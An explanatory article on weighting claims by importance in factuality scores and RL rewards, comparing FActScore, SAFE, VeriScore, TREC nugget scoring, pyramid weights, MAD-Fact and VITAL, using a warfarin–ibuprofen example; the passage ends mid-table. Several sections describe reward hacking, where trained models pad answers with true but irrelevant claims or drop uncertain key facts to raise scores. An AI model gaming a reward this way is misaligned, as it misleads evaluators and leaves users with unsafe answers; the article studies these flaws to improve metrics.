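# Weighting extracted claims by importance in factuality scores and rewards

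## How claim-level scores work and what equal counting rewards

A factuality score estimates how much of a text is true. A one-word answer is easy to score because it is either right or wrong, but language models mostly write longer answers, which usually mix true and false statements. Researchers therefore split an answer into claims (short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information), check each claim, and report the share found to be true. Papers also call these claims atomic facts or subclaims. Researchers use the scores to compare models, and developers also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase them.

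Most claim-level scores count every claim equally, so a wrong birth year in an aside lowers an answer's score as much as a wrong reply to the question itself. Importance weighting is the proposal to give each claim a number, its importance weight, that sets how much the claim counts.

### Extracting and checking claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of the method. Min and colleagues had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people. A language model broke each biography into claims (claim extraction), and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The supported share was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost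 about $4 to annotate, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and has a language model use them to judge whether the claim is true. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

The human and automatic versions treat irrelevant claims differently. The published human percentages can be reproduced only by keeping irrelevant claims in the denominator, so an irrelevant claim lowered the score as much as a false one. The automatic version has no label for irrelevance, so a true but irrelevant claim raises the score.

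SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. Between extraction and checking, it adds two steps in which a language model rewrites each claim to stand alone, replacing "the film" with the film's title, and then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. It checks claims against Google Search results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that SAFE takes about 28 minutes and costs about 49 cents per answer. On 786 claims from biographies, SAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators 84% of the time, compared with 70% for FActScore, mainly because the single Wikipedia page FActScore uses leaves out many true facts.

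Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found faults in SAFE's claim lists. Some claims were opinions, and others were trivial ("3.2 is a number"). One sentence about a museum became four overlapping claims, beginning with the claim that the museum is a place. SAFE's relevance check also discarded claims that should have been checked. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and reads each sentence with its neighbours so it needs no rewriting step. It uses each claim as a search query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its primary metric, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

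SAFE's relevance check was in effect a crude importance weight of zero or one. VeriScore has no such check, and Zhao and colleagues omitted it from their evaluator because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in current models' answers. However, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found such statements in about two fifths of the long answers from most of the trained models they tested.

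### Precision, recall at K and the warfarin question

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is P = S/T. A model can reach perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so evaluators want a second quantity that falls when an answer leaves things out. Factual recall in the strict sense is the share of a reference list that the answer covers, where the reference list contains the facts a good answer should have. For most questions nobody has drawn up such a list. SAFE and VeriScore use a fixed budget of K supported claims instead:

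R_K = min(1, S/K)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller one:

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K)

The choice of K strongly affects the score. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE's designers based K on the response lengths that people prefer, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 but 66.4 at K = 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the models under comparison. Amatya and colleagues showed that changing which models are in that pool can change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Any K true claims are enough for full recall, whatever they are about.

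Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. It is not, as a rule, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The model's answer makes four claims:

- ibuprofen and warfarin are safe together (false)
- paracetamol is the usual alternative painkiller (true)
- warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting (true)
- ibuprofen first went on sale in a certain year (true)

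The first claim is vital, meaning that the answer fails its question if the claim is missing or wrong. The last is a filler claim, true but of no use to this patient. Equal counting gives the answer 3/4 = 0.75. If the model adds twelve more filler claims, about things like the tablet's colour or the inventor's career, precision rises to 15/16 = 0.94, even though the dangerous sentence is still there. Padding means adding filler or repeating claims to raise a score.

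The table compares padding with two other ways of changing the answer, taking K = 10 for the sake of illustration.

| Version of the answer | S | T | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Dangerous claim deleted | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Dangerous claim corrected | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Twelve true filler claims added | 15 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Precision does not distinguish an answer that corrects the error from one that avoids the question. F1@10 separates the two slightly, but it scores the padded answer far above both. The padded answer scores so high because of the recall term, which evaluators added to keep models from saying too little.

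Padding has a limit, because an added claim raises precision, on average, only if its probability of being true exceeds the answer's current precision. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to about 90.5% at 500. They attributed this to the model running out of facts it could recall reliably. The limit doesn't apply to obvious facts. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pushed FActScore above 80% with text that contained almost no information.

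This insensitivity to vital errors also appears outside invented examples. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries in a paragraph each, then edit each answer to falsify or remove its most important piece of information. On questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore was 82.6 for the original answers, 76.6 when the key fact was wrong, and 82.8 when it was missing. The edits were artificial, and some of the "wrong" answers still contained the right fact further down, so part of the insensitivity may come from the editing. Removing the key fact didn't lower the average score because precision has no term for what an answer leaves out.

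Developers turn these scores into training signals in several ways. Amatya and colleagues describe FLAME, which ranks pairs of answers by precision and trains the model to prefer the higher one. Another method, FactAlign, labels an answer desirable if its F1@100 exceeds the model's own average. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If the four versions in the table formed such a group and F1@10 were the reward, the average would be 0.61. The padded answer would score 0.36 above it, and the corrected answer, the only one that is right about the drugs, would score 0.04 below it. Training would therefore make the padded answer more likely and the corrected answer less likely.

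Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met both problems when they built a reward of this kind. Optimising for precision alone made answers shorter and less detailed. Once detail counted too, a model could collect reward with true statements that were beside the point. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and went on to list correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three terms:

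S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J

Here J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ weight the second and third terms. In the warfarin example, padding raises the first term from 0.60 to 0.88 and doubles the logarithm in the second. Only J, a single judgment of the whole answer, can count against the padding.

### Five things "important" can mean

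Weighting the claims by importance is a possible remedy, but "important" has at least five senses in this literature. The table shows how the four claims might rank under each, with 1 as the most important.

| Claim | Relevance | Salience (topic: warfarin) | Informativeness | Agreement (ten reference pages on warfarin) | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe together or not | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1= | 1= |
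| Alternative painkiller | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1= |
| What warfarin is | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1= | 3 |
| Year ibuprofen went on sale | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Relevance is how directly a claim helps answer the question. Wanner and colleagues use this sense when they have a language model rank claims by how central they are to the query, regardless of whether they are correct.

Salience is how central a fact is to the topic, whatever the exact question. An encyclopedia entry on warfarin opens by explaining what warfarin is, so that claim moves to the top when claims are ranked by salience. If the topic is ibuprofen, the year of first sale also moves up. Min and colleagues describe an answer that fails on salience, a short biography of Mary I of England that gets its facts right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

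Informativeness is how much a reader learns from a claim if they know only what kind of thing is being discussed. Jiang and colleagues measure it as the negative logarithm of the claim's probability given a few statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists", so claims that are harder to guess get more weight. On the warfarin question, this can give the vital claim less weight than a trivial date. If a reader thinks "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely, the vital claim carries one bit, while a year picked from a hundred equally likely years carries 6.6 bits. These odds are made up, but the problem is general, because answers to yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than trivia. One version of their weight also includes a relevance judgement.

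Agreement is the number of sources or experts that include the fact. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004 for judging summaries, weights a fact by the number of human-written summaries that contain it. Other evaluators have counted the votes of human assessors. The result depends on which sources or experts one counts. Ten reference pages would all define warfarin, but ten pharmacists answering this patient probably wouldn't all do so. No good source says that the two drugs are safe together, so if the weight came from literal matches, the worst error in the answer would have a weight of zero and would not lower the score. The count therefore has to include all the sources that address the point, whether they support the claim or contradict it.

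A claim's potential harm is the damage that could follow if it is wrong and somebody acts on it. *VetScore* (2026), a scoring method for veterinary answers, instructs the grader (the person or language model that labels claims) to rate each claim's potential harm from 1 to 5, regardless of whether the claim is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that a false contraindication or treatment instruction can be far riskier than another equally false statement. In the warfarin example, harm and relevance mostly agree, but they differ on the alternative painkiller. A patient who did not ask for an alternative may still take whatever the answer names, and if that drug also promotes bleeding, the damage is the same. Omissions can also cause harm, but weights on the claims an answer contains cannot account for them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice with severity-weighted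 precision and recall, found that most severe errors were omissions.

The grader's doubt about whether a claim is true is separate from all five. Such doubt is common. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 flagged statements and classed 284 as real hallucinations and 235 as mistakes by the automatic verifier. Statements flagged in all four arms of the experiment were real hallucinations 56% of the time, against 26% for those flagged in only one. The number of arms in which a statement is flagged therefore indicates how far to trust the flag, but not how much the error matters. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting only cases where both human annotators agreed.

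When the grader is unsure whether a claim is true, it is safer to reflect that doubt in the verdict than in the weight. A claim that is 70% likely to be true then receives credit for 0.7 of its weight, and the weight itself stays the same. Lowering the weight instead would be a mistake in the warfarin example, because the vital claim would count less for being hard to check. A grader can confirm the year of first sale in seconds, but the interaction may depend on dose, duration and the patient's history.

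### The case for equal weights

Min and colleagues list the equal importance of claims as one of three assumptions behind FActScore. The others are that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They consider that biographies checked against Wikipedia meet the assumptions "to a reasonable degree". They argue that biographies are objective and specific and that Wikipedia is fairly consistent with itself, but these reasons concern only the other two assumptions. For equal importance, they only cite *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for the human evaluation of long summaries. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) restates the assumption with the same citation.

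*LongEval* also assumes equal weighting. Krishna and colleagues state this in a footnote and add that some units may matter more than others. In discussing limitations, they write that unequal weights may be a good strategy where evaluators have some notion of how critical a unit is, and they name two candidates: the Pyramid counts and, in medicine, the PICO elements (population, intervention, comparison and outcome). They don't adopt unequal weights because importance is hard to define consistently across domains and depends on the individual reader. Both difficulties are real. A sentence explaining what warfarin is has no use for a pharmacist, but a relative who has just taken over the patient's pills may need it badly.

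Their experiments also give equal weights some practical support. Annotators rated 120 summaries as a whole, and also judged them clause by clause, answering yes or no for each clause and taking a plain average. Scores from different annotators varied by 14.0 points on a 100-point scale with the first method and 7.8 with the second, and both methods put the systems in the same order. Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries nearly the same way as judging all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89). This shortcut suits equal weights particularly well, because if one claim carried most of the weight, a random half would miss it half the time.

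When Lage and Ostermann rebuilt FActScore entirely with open models, the ten models they scored also kept their order, even though the scores fell sharply, with GPT-4 going from 73.1 to 50.1. For some tasks, nobody has a better method than counting claims equally. Wanner and colleagues, who argue for weighting, concede that in a biography it is unclear whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most. Jiang and colleagues treat uniform weights as the option for an evaluator who knows nothing about what the user needs.

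Counting claims equally still gives some ideas more weight than others, because an idea's weight depends on how many claims the extractor splits it into. If "warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting" becomes two claims, one that warfarin is a drug and one that it slows clotting, the definition gets twice the weight of a drug interaction extracted as one claim, even though nobody chose that weighting. The extracted claims can also change between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, fewer than half of the claim lists were identical.

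The evidence from rankings also covers less than a developer needs. Krishna and colleagues compared three sources of summaries on each dataset, one of them human, and averaged over many texts. At that scale, errors in vital claims and errors in trivial ones may well rise and fall together, in which case equal counting does little damage to the ranking. But a developer uses a reward to choose among a handful of answers to one question, and with so few answers, averaging can't make up for counting a wrong sentence about warfarin the same as a trivial error.

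## Taking weights from a list of facts the answer should contain

An evaluator can settle the weights before anyone reads the answer. The evaluator draws up a reference list and gives each fact on it a weight. A grader then checks which of those facts the answer states, and the score is weighted recall:

R_w = weight of the listed facts that the answer states / total weight of the list

Suppose the list for the warfarin question has three facts: patients on warfarin should normally avoid ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk (weight 4), paracetamol is the usual alternative (weight 3), and warfarin slows blood clotting (weight 2). The original answer states the second and third facts but gets the first wrong, so it scores 5/9 = 0.56. Adding twelve filler claims doesn't change the score, because they match nothing on the list. Correcting the dangerous claim raises the score to 1.

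The weights belong to the list, so the model cannot change them and controls only which of the listed facts it states. However, deleting the dangerous claim also leaves the score at 0.56. Recall scores a wrong fact the same as a missing one, so evaluators usually combine it with a second measure, such as precision or length.

### Vital and okay nuggets

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used such lists long before language models wrote long answers. In 2003, its question answering systems had to answer definition questions as well as questions that asked for a single fact or a list (Voorhees, 2003, *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*). *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees) describes an earlier pilot of the scoring method, with 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?".

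In the pilot, a human assessor wrote a list of facts, which TREC calls nuggets. The assessor had to be able to decide, yes or no, whether a response contained each nugget. The assessor then marked the nuggets that a good definition had to include as "vital". TREC calls the others "okay".

Recall covers only the vital nuggets. Precision was harder to define, because assessors could not reliably count all the facts in a response, and Voorhees used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget that a response matches, vital or okay, earns it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Let r be the number of vital nuggets matched, a the number of okay nuggets matched, N the number of vital nuggets on the list, and l the length of the response. The official score, as Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, set it out, is equivalent to:

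R = r / N

P = min(1, 100 · (r + a) / l)

F = (β² + 1) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The parameter β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. TREC set it to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in 2004 and 2005. An okay nugget adds nothing to recall but raises the length allowance by 100 characters, so a system that states it briefly neither gains nor loses.

One question in the pilot was who Christopher Reeve is. The assessor's list had three vital nuggets (his work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment) and three okay ones. One response matched two vital nuggets and one okay nugget, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. It was about 170 characters long, which is within the allowance, so its precision P was 1. With β = 5, its score was 0.68.

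If the system had padded this response to 600 characters with text that matched no nuggets, P would have dropped to 0.5, but F at β = 5 would have dropped only to 0.66. At β = 1, the same padding would have cut F from 0.80 to 0.57. If the extra text had contained the third vital nugget, F at β = 5 would have risen to 0.98. The length allowance therefore did little to deter padding at β = 5, which TREC chose in 2003 and Voorhees describes as arbitrary.

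The TREC lists also depended partly on the answers, because assessors wrote the lists after reading all the systems' responses and material from the question's author. A fact that only one system mentioned could get onto the list, though the assessor still decided whether it was vital. This approach let the list include good facts the question's author had not thought of.

### Replacing one assessor's label with a count

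Under the TREC method, one person decides which facts are vital. The pyramid method instead weights each fact by the number of human-written summaries that mention it. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, had several people summarise the same news articles in 100 words. Annotators divided the summaries into units of content and matched those with the same meaning. In four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, the accusation against two Libyans had a weight of 4, and the date of their indictment, which one writer left out, had a weight of 3. The writers didn't have to rate importance, but the 100-word limit made them leave out most of what they had read.

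A new summary's score is its total weight divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. Suppose the pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four units of weight 3. The best four-unit summary has a total of 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, so a summary whose units weigh 4, 3, 1 and 0 scores 8/14 = 0.57. None of the reference writers mentioned the unit of weight 0. Adding another unit of weight 0 lowers the score to 8/17 = 0.47, because the best five-unit summary has a total of 17.

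These weights are unreliable when they come from few summaries. With a single reference summary, a new summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote the reference. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that an evaluator needs at least five reference summaries. One summary about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three references but 0.52 against nine. It had left out four facts, including the airline's failed rescue talks with Cathay Pacific, that had low weights with three references and high weights with nine. The list of facts also kept growing, from 34 to 40 facts with four summaries to about 60 with ten.

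Lin and Demner-Fushman applied the idea to TREC after finding two kinds of instability in the vital and okay labels. First, many lists had very few vital nuggets. In 2005, 21 of the 75 questions had only one or two. The only vital nugget about the F-16 fighter jet was that the first ones dated from 1974, so a system that missed this date scored zero whatever else it reported. The median score across systems was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005, so the score could not distinguish between most of the systems on those questions.

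Second, the labels depended on the assessor. Nine more people relabelled every nugget from the three years. The number of 2004 questions with a median score of zero was 29 under one person's labels and 49 under another's. The ranking of the systems changed less. Lin and Demner-Fushman compared rankings with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. The official ranking and the rankings from the nine other assessors had an average τ of 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the year.

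Their remedy was to weight each nugget by the number of assessors, out of ten, who called it vital, divided by the highest such count for that question. Recall is then the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of all nuggets. On the question about AARP, an American organisation for older people, the four nuggets that NIST had marked as vital received weights of 0.7 to 1.0, and the five okay nuggets received 0 to 0.2. An answer that mentioned only AARP's volunteers (0.2) and its spending on research and education (0.1) would have zero recall under the official labels. With votes, its recall is 0.3/3.9 = 0.08, which is higher than that of an answer with nothing useful in it.

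With weights from votes, the number of questions with a median of zero fell to 17, 23 and 27 in the three years. The combined ranking also agreed better with the individual assessors' rankings, with an average τ of 0.93 to 0.94. Part of that improvement follows from the method, because each assessor's own votes made up a tenth of the weights. Adding a second assessor produced most of the gain in agreement, but the number of zero medians kept falling until there were about five assessors, the number that Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend. Voting took little effort, since the assessors saw only the question and the nuggets and made snap judgments. TREC adopted the method in 2006, and Dang and Lin found in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* that combining several assessors' votes made the evaluation more stable there too.

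### Nugget lists from a language model

In 2024, TREC returned to nuggets to evaluate systems that search a collection of web pages and write an answer of up to 400 words. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o for the steps that assessors once did by hand. The model reads the relevant passages in batches and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets. It then labels each nugget vital or okay, and the 20 most important ones form the final list. It separately judges whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all.

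Pradeep and colleagues defined six scores. A fully supported nugget earns 1 and a partially supported one earns 0.5, or 0 in the strict versions. The table shows the scores for one GPT-4o answer about African rulers' role in the triangular trade. They published two sets of labels for this answer. In one, the model wrote the list of nuggets and matched it to the answer. In the other, a NIST assessor edited a model-written list and did the matching by hand.

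| Score | What it averages over | Automatic | Human-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Every nugget, equally | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| All Strict | The same, without partial credit | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Vital | Vital nuggets only | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Vital Strict (the main score) | The same, without partial credit | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Weighted | Vital nuggets at 1, okay nuggets at 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Weighted Strict | The same, without partial credit | 0.42 | 0.25 |

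This answer's score depends more on whether the list and the matching are manual or automatic than on which of the three strict formulas is used. The assessor's list had 6 vital nuggets and 12 okay ones, against 9 and 6 on the automatic list, and the answer fully supported only one of the assessor's vital nuggets. On the assessor's list, the Weighted score gives the 12 okay nuggets, at 0.5 each, the same total weight as the 6 vital ones. Over 45 sets of answers to 21 questions, the automatic and manual versions of Vital Strict ranked whole systems similarly (τ = 0.78), but they agreed much less on individual answers, which are what a reward has to score (τ = 0.32).

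None of the six scores has a length allowance, and longer answers tended to cover more vital nuggets. The scores also don't penalize false statements, because graders check only for the listed facts.

Pradeep and colleagues gave the assessors 30 suggested nuggets without importance labels. Each list took about an hour to edit, which the researchers take as a sign that the assessors were not simply approving the model's suggestions. Dietz warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that common ways of involving human experts can anchor them and lead them to simply approve what a model suggests. In her annotation tool, people identify the important information, and language models only match it to the answers.

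### MAD-Fact: counting what other models mention

Writing several reference summaries by hand is too expensive for thousands of questions, so in *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the human writers with three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus, which they call expert models. Each expert model answers the question, another model splits the answers into claims, and claims with the same meaning are combined to give a single list of distinct claims. A claim made by f expert models has weight f + 1, so the possible weights are 2, 3 and 4.

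The answer under evaluation goes through the same claim extraction. Three copies of a model, each with a different role such as critic or scientist, then search for evidence, debate whether each claim is true, and vote. (MAD stands for multi-agent debate.) Let W_true and W_false be the total weights of the answer's true and false claims, and W_list the total weight of the list:

P_w = W_true / (W_true + W_false)

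R_w@γ = min(1, W_true / (γ · W_list))

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. The parameter γ allows for redundancy in the list. At γ = 0.8, an answer reaches full recall by covering facts that carry 80% of the list's weight.

The weighting rule covers only claims that at least one expert model made, but both formulas also need weights for the answer's other claims. An evaluator could give those claims a weight of 0, as in the pyramid method, or a weight of 1, by extending the rule f + 1 to f = 0. The choice matters most for false claims, which are rarely on the list.

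In the warfarin example, suppose all three expert models warn against the combination, two name paracetamol and one explains what warfarin is. The weights are then 4, 3 and 2, as before. Neither the false claim that the drugs are safe together nor the year ibuprofen was first sold is on the list.

| Weight of an unlisted claim | P_w | R_w at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| 1 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
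| 0, but a false claim takes the weight of the listed fact it contradicts | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| 1, but a false claim takes the weight of the listed fact it contradicts | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

Under either of the first two rules, weighted precision is higher than the 0.75 that equal counting gives. It falls below 0.75 only if the evaluator matches the false claim to the listed fact it contradicts. A weight of 1 for unlisted claims also adds true filler to W_true, so the twelve added claims would raise recall to its maximum.

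The same difficulty affects the example Ning and colleagues use to argue for weighting. Two models answer a question about China's largest ethnic minority, and each makes one false claim out of four. One correctly names the Zhuang but understates their number, while the other names the Han, who are the country's majority. The second error is worse, but if a claim gets its weight only from the expert models that made it, and none of them made either mistake, both errors get the same weight. The score could still separate the two answers, because only the first earns weight for naming the Zhuang.

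Counting mentions also measures consensus, which can be wrong. Ning and colleagues describe no step that checks the merged list for errors. If all three expert models repeat a popular misconception, it goes onto the list with a weight of 4. An answer that avoids the misconception cannot earn that weight, and one that corrects it makes a claim that isn't on the list. Models that learned from much the same web pages also don't provide independent opinions, so a weight of 4 may reflect one widely copied source.

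Ning and colleagues scored nine models on 250 questions from LongFact, a set of 2,280 English questions that call for long answers, and on 250 from LongHalluQA, a Chinese set they built. On LongFact, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest weighted precision (0.91) but the lowest weighted recall at γ = 1 (0.25), and it came last overall. GPT-4-Turbo came first, with a weighted precision of 0.88 and a weighted recall of 0.45. Two people rated the models' answers to 50 of the LongFact questions, and their ratings correlated with the weighted score at r = 0.70 (p = 0.036). The p-value is consistent with a correlation over nine points, one per model, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.93. Ning and colleagues don't report the correlation for an unweighted score, so we can't tell from this result whether the weights helped.

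### Rating facts for relevance and salience

A language model can also rate the importance of each listed fact directly. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list from retrieved documents. They search Wikipedia or the web for the question, have a model extract facts from the passages, and merge near-duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r) and for salience (s). They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them:

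importance = α · (r − 1)/4 + β · (s − 1)/4

Here α and β set how much each of the two ratings counts (this β is unrelated to TREC's). Jafari and colleagues set both to 1 for their combined score, so importance runs from 0 to 2. They rank the facts by importance and can keep either a fixed number from the top or only those that reach a minimum importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the kept facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the kept facts.

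Because the two ratings are added, an answer that covers two middling facts can earn as much as one that covers the most important fact. A fact rated 5 on both scales has an importance of 2, and a fact rated 3 on both has an importance of 1.

The paper's text uses salience in its usual sense of centrality to the topic, but its prompt defines it as how important a sentence is for answering the query compared with the other sentences, with 5 reserved for facts whose omission would seriously harm the answer. The explanation of what warfarin is would score high under the first definition and only moderately under the second. The model followed the prompt, so both ratings measure usefulness for the question, and the combined score probably contains less information about the topic than the text suggests. Jafari and colleagues do not report comparing the ratings with human judgments.

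The extraction step also affects which facts get rated. Its prompt instructs the model to extract facts that offer new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. This favours informative facts over basic ones, and a basic fact the extractor omits cannot receive a weight later. The TREC 2024 prompt similarly calls for nuggets with more interesting information.

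Jafari and colleagues tested six models, four with open weights plus GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They used the 183 biographies from FActScore, 200 LongFact questions, and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection that a language model generated from existing documents. With all facts counted equally, recall was 3% to 11% on biographies, 30% to 44% on LongFact and 4% to 9% on LongForm. The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. This is true of every model on biographies and LongForm, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact.

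They then used the importance ratings to compare coverage of the top-ranked fact, the top five and the whole list. Models covered a few highly important facts better than they covered everything relevant. For the top fact, ranking by relevance alone often gave lower recall than the combined score, while ranking by salience alone gave about the same or slightly higher recall. On the full list, relevance alone often did as well as the combined score or slightly better. Jafari and colleagues take this as support for combining the ratings. However, higher recall under a ranking shows only that models tend to include the facts it puts first, which may not be the facts a reader most needs. A ranking that put the most common trivia first could also produce high recall.

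The lists were short, averaging 11.4 facts for a biography, 7.4 for a LongFact question and 10.2 for a LongForm prompt. Gemini's LongFact answers contained roughly 60 claims each, about eight for every listed fact. Precision also suffers, because Jafari and colleagues check an answer's claims against the same retrieved documents. No model's precision exceeded 14.1% on the biographies, whereas the much older ChatGPT scored 58.3% in the original FActScore study. The most likely explanation is that the retrieved passages contained too little to confirm most of what the models wrote. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or noisy evidence can distort the reference list and the recall estimates that depend on it.

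### Correct facts that the list lacks

Suppose an answer tells the warfarin patient that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen. This is true and could prevent a bleed, but the retrieved pages may not mention it. Under the 2003 TREC formula, the warning uses characters without increasing the allowance. The pyramid method gives it no weight, but it still raises the total that the best possible summary could reach. It doesn't affect the TREC 2024 scores or Jafari and colleagues' recall measure, but their precision measure would count it as unsupported.

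The problem grows as the models under evaluation improve, because a better model is more likely to know facts that the sources or expert models left out. Voting doesn't add these facts to the list, and Lin and Demner-Fushman note that their assessors could only reweight existing nuggets. Assessors can find missing facts by reading the answers first, as they did at TREC in 2003. But a model's answers keep changing during training, so the evaluator would have to keep updating the list, and the answers would then influence the weights used to score them.

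## Labelling the answer's own claims by relevance to the question

A grader can also assign importance to the claims an answer makes. The warning that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen then gets a weight even if no reference page mentions it. So does the false claim that ibuprofen and warfarin are safe together, which no list of correct facts would contain. Wanner and colleagues based a set of metrics called VITAL on this idea, using TREC's vital and okay labels and adding a third.

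### Ranking claims without judging them

Like FActScore, VITAL first splits an answer into claims, using GPT-4o. GPT-4o then receives the query with the whole list of claims and ranks them by importance to the query. In the same reply, it labels each claim vital (it directly addresses the core of the query), okay (useful but not essential) or less important. A later step checks the claims against reference documents.

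The ranking prompt tells the model to ignore correctness, because ranking claims lower for looking false would give the worst errors the least weight. In the prompt's example, "Washington, D.C. is the capital of Canada" is a vital claim. The model must also keep claims about the same point together, even when they contradict each other.

VITAL has four metrics. Two of them are shares:

Vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims in the answer

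Vital recall = vital facts on the reference list that the answer states / all vital facts on the list

The reference list for recall is built from source documents with the TREC 2024 track's automated method. Vital recall is therefore in effect that track's Vital Strict score, and the new part is how precision is measured.

The other two metrics are flags on the whole answer. The error flag (VITAL_RLP in the paper) is 1 if any vital claim is unsupported, and the omission flag (VITAL_RLR) is 1 if the answer omits at least one vital fact on the list. Averaged over many answers, each flag gives the percentage of answers with that fault, so lower is better.

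Suppose GPT-4o labels only the claim about taking the two drugs together as vital, and the list's only vital fact is the warning against combining them.

| Version of the warfarin answer | Vital precision | Error flag | Vital recall | Omission flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0/1 = 0 | 1 | 0/1 = 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous claim deleted | 0/0, no value | 0 | 0/1 = 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous claim corrected | 1/1 = 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1 | 0 |
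| Twelve true filler claims added | 0/1 = 0 | 1 | 0/1 = 0 | 1 |

Padding raised ordinary precision from 0.75 to 0.94, but it does not change any of these metrics because none of the added claims is vital. Deleting the dangerous claim clears the error flag, and only the recall metrics show that the answer no longer addresses the question. Rewarding vital precision alone would therefore encourage a model to leave out a key fact it has low confidence in.

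Vital precision gives each vital claim a weight of 1 and every other claim a weight of 0. Suppose the answer named aspirin instead of paracetamol as the alternative painkiller. Aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, but if GPT-4o labels the claim "okay" rather than "vital", the mistake doesn't lower vital precision.

### The VITALERRORS test

Wanner and colleagues tested the metrics on VITALERRORS, their benchmark of 6,733 queries from six existing datasets. Of these, 3,733 are open-ended, such as requests for a biography, and 3,000 have a single answer. GPT-4o wrote the answers and then edited them to remove or falsify the key fact. It also did the ranking and grading.

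The table shows the average percentages for each version.

| Questions | Metric | Normal | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| | Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| | Error flag (lower is better) | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| | Recall of all listed facts | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
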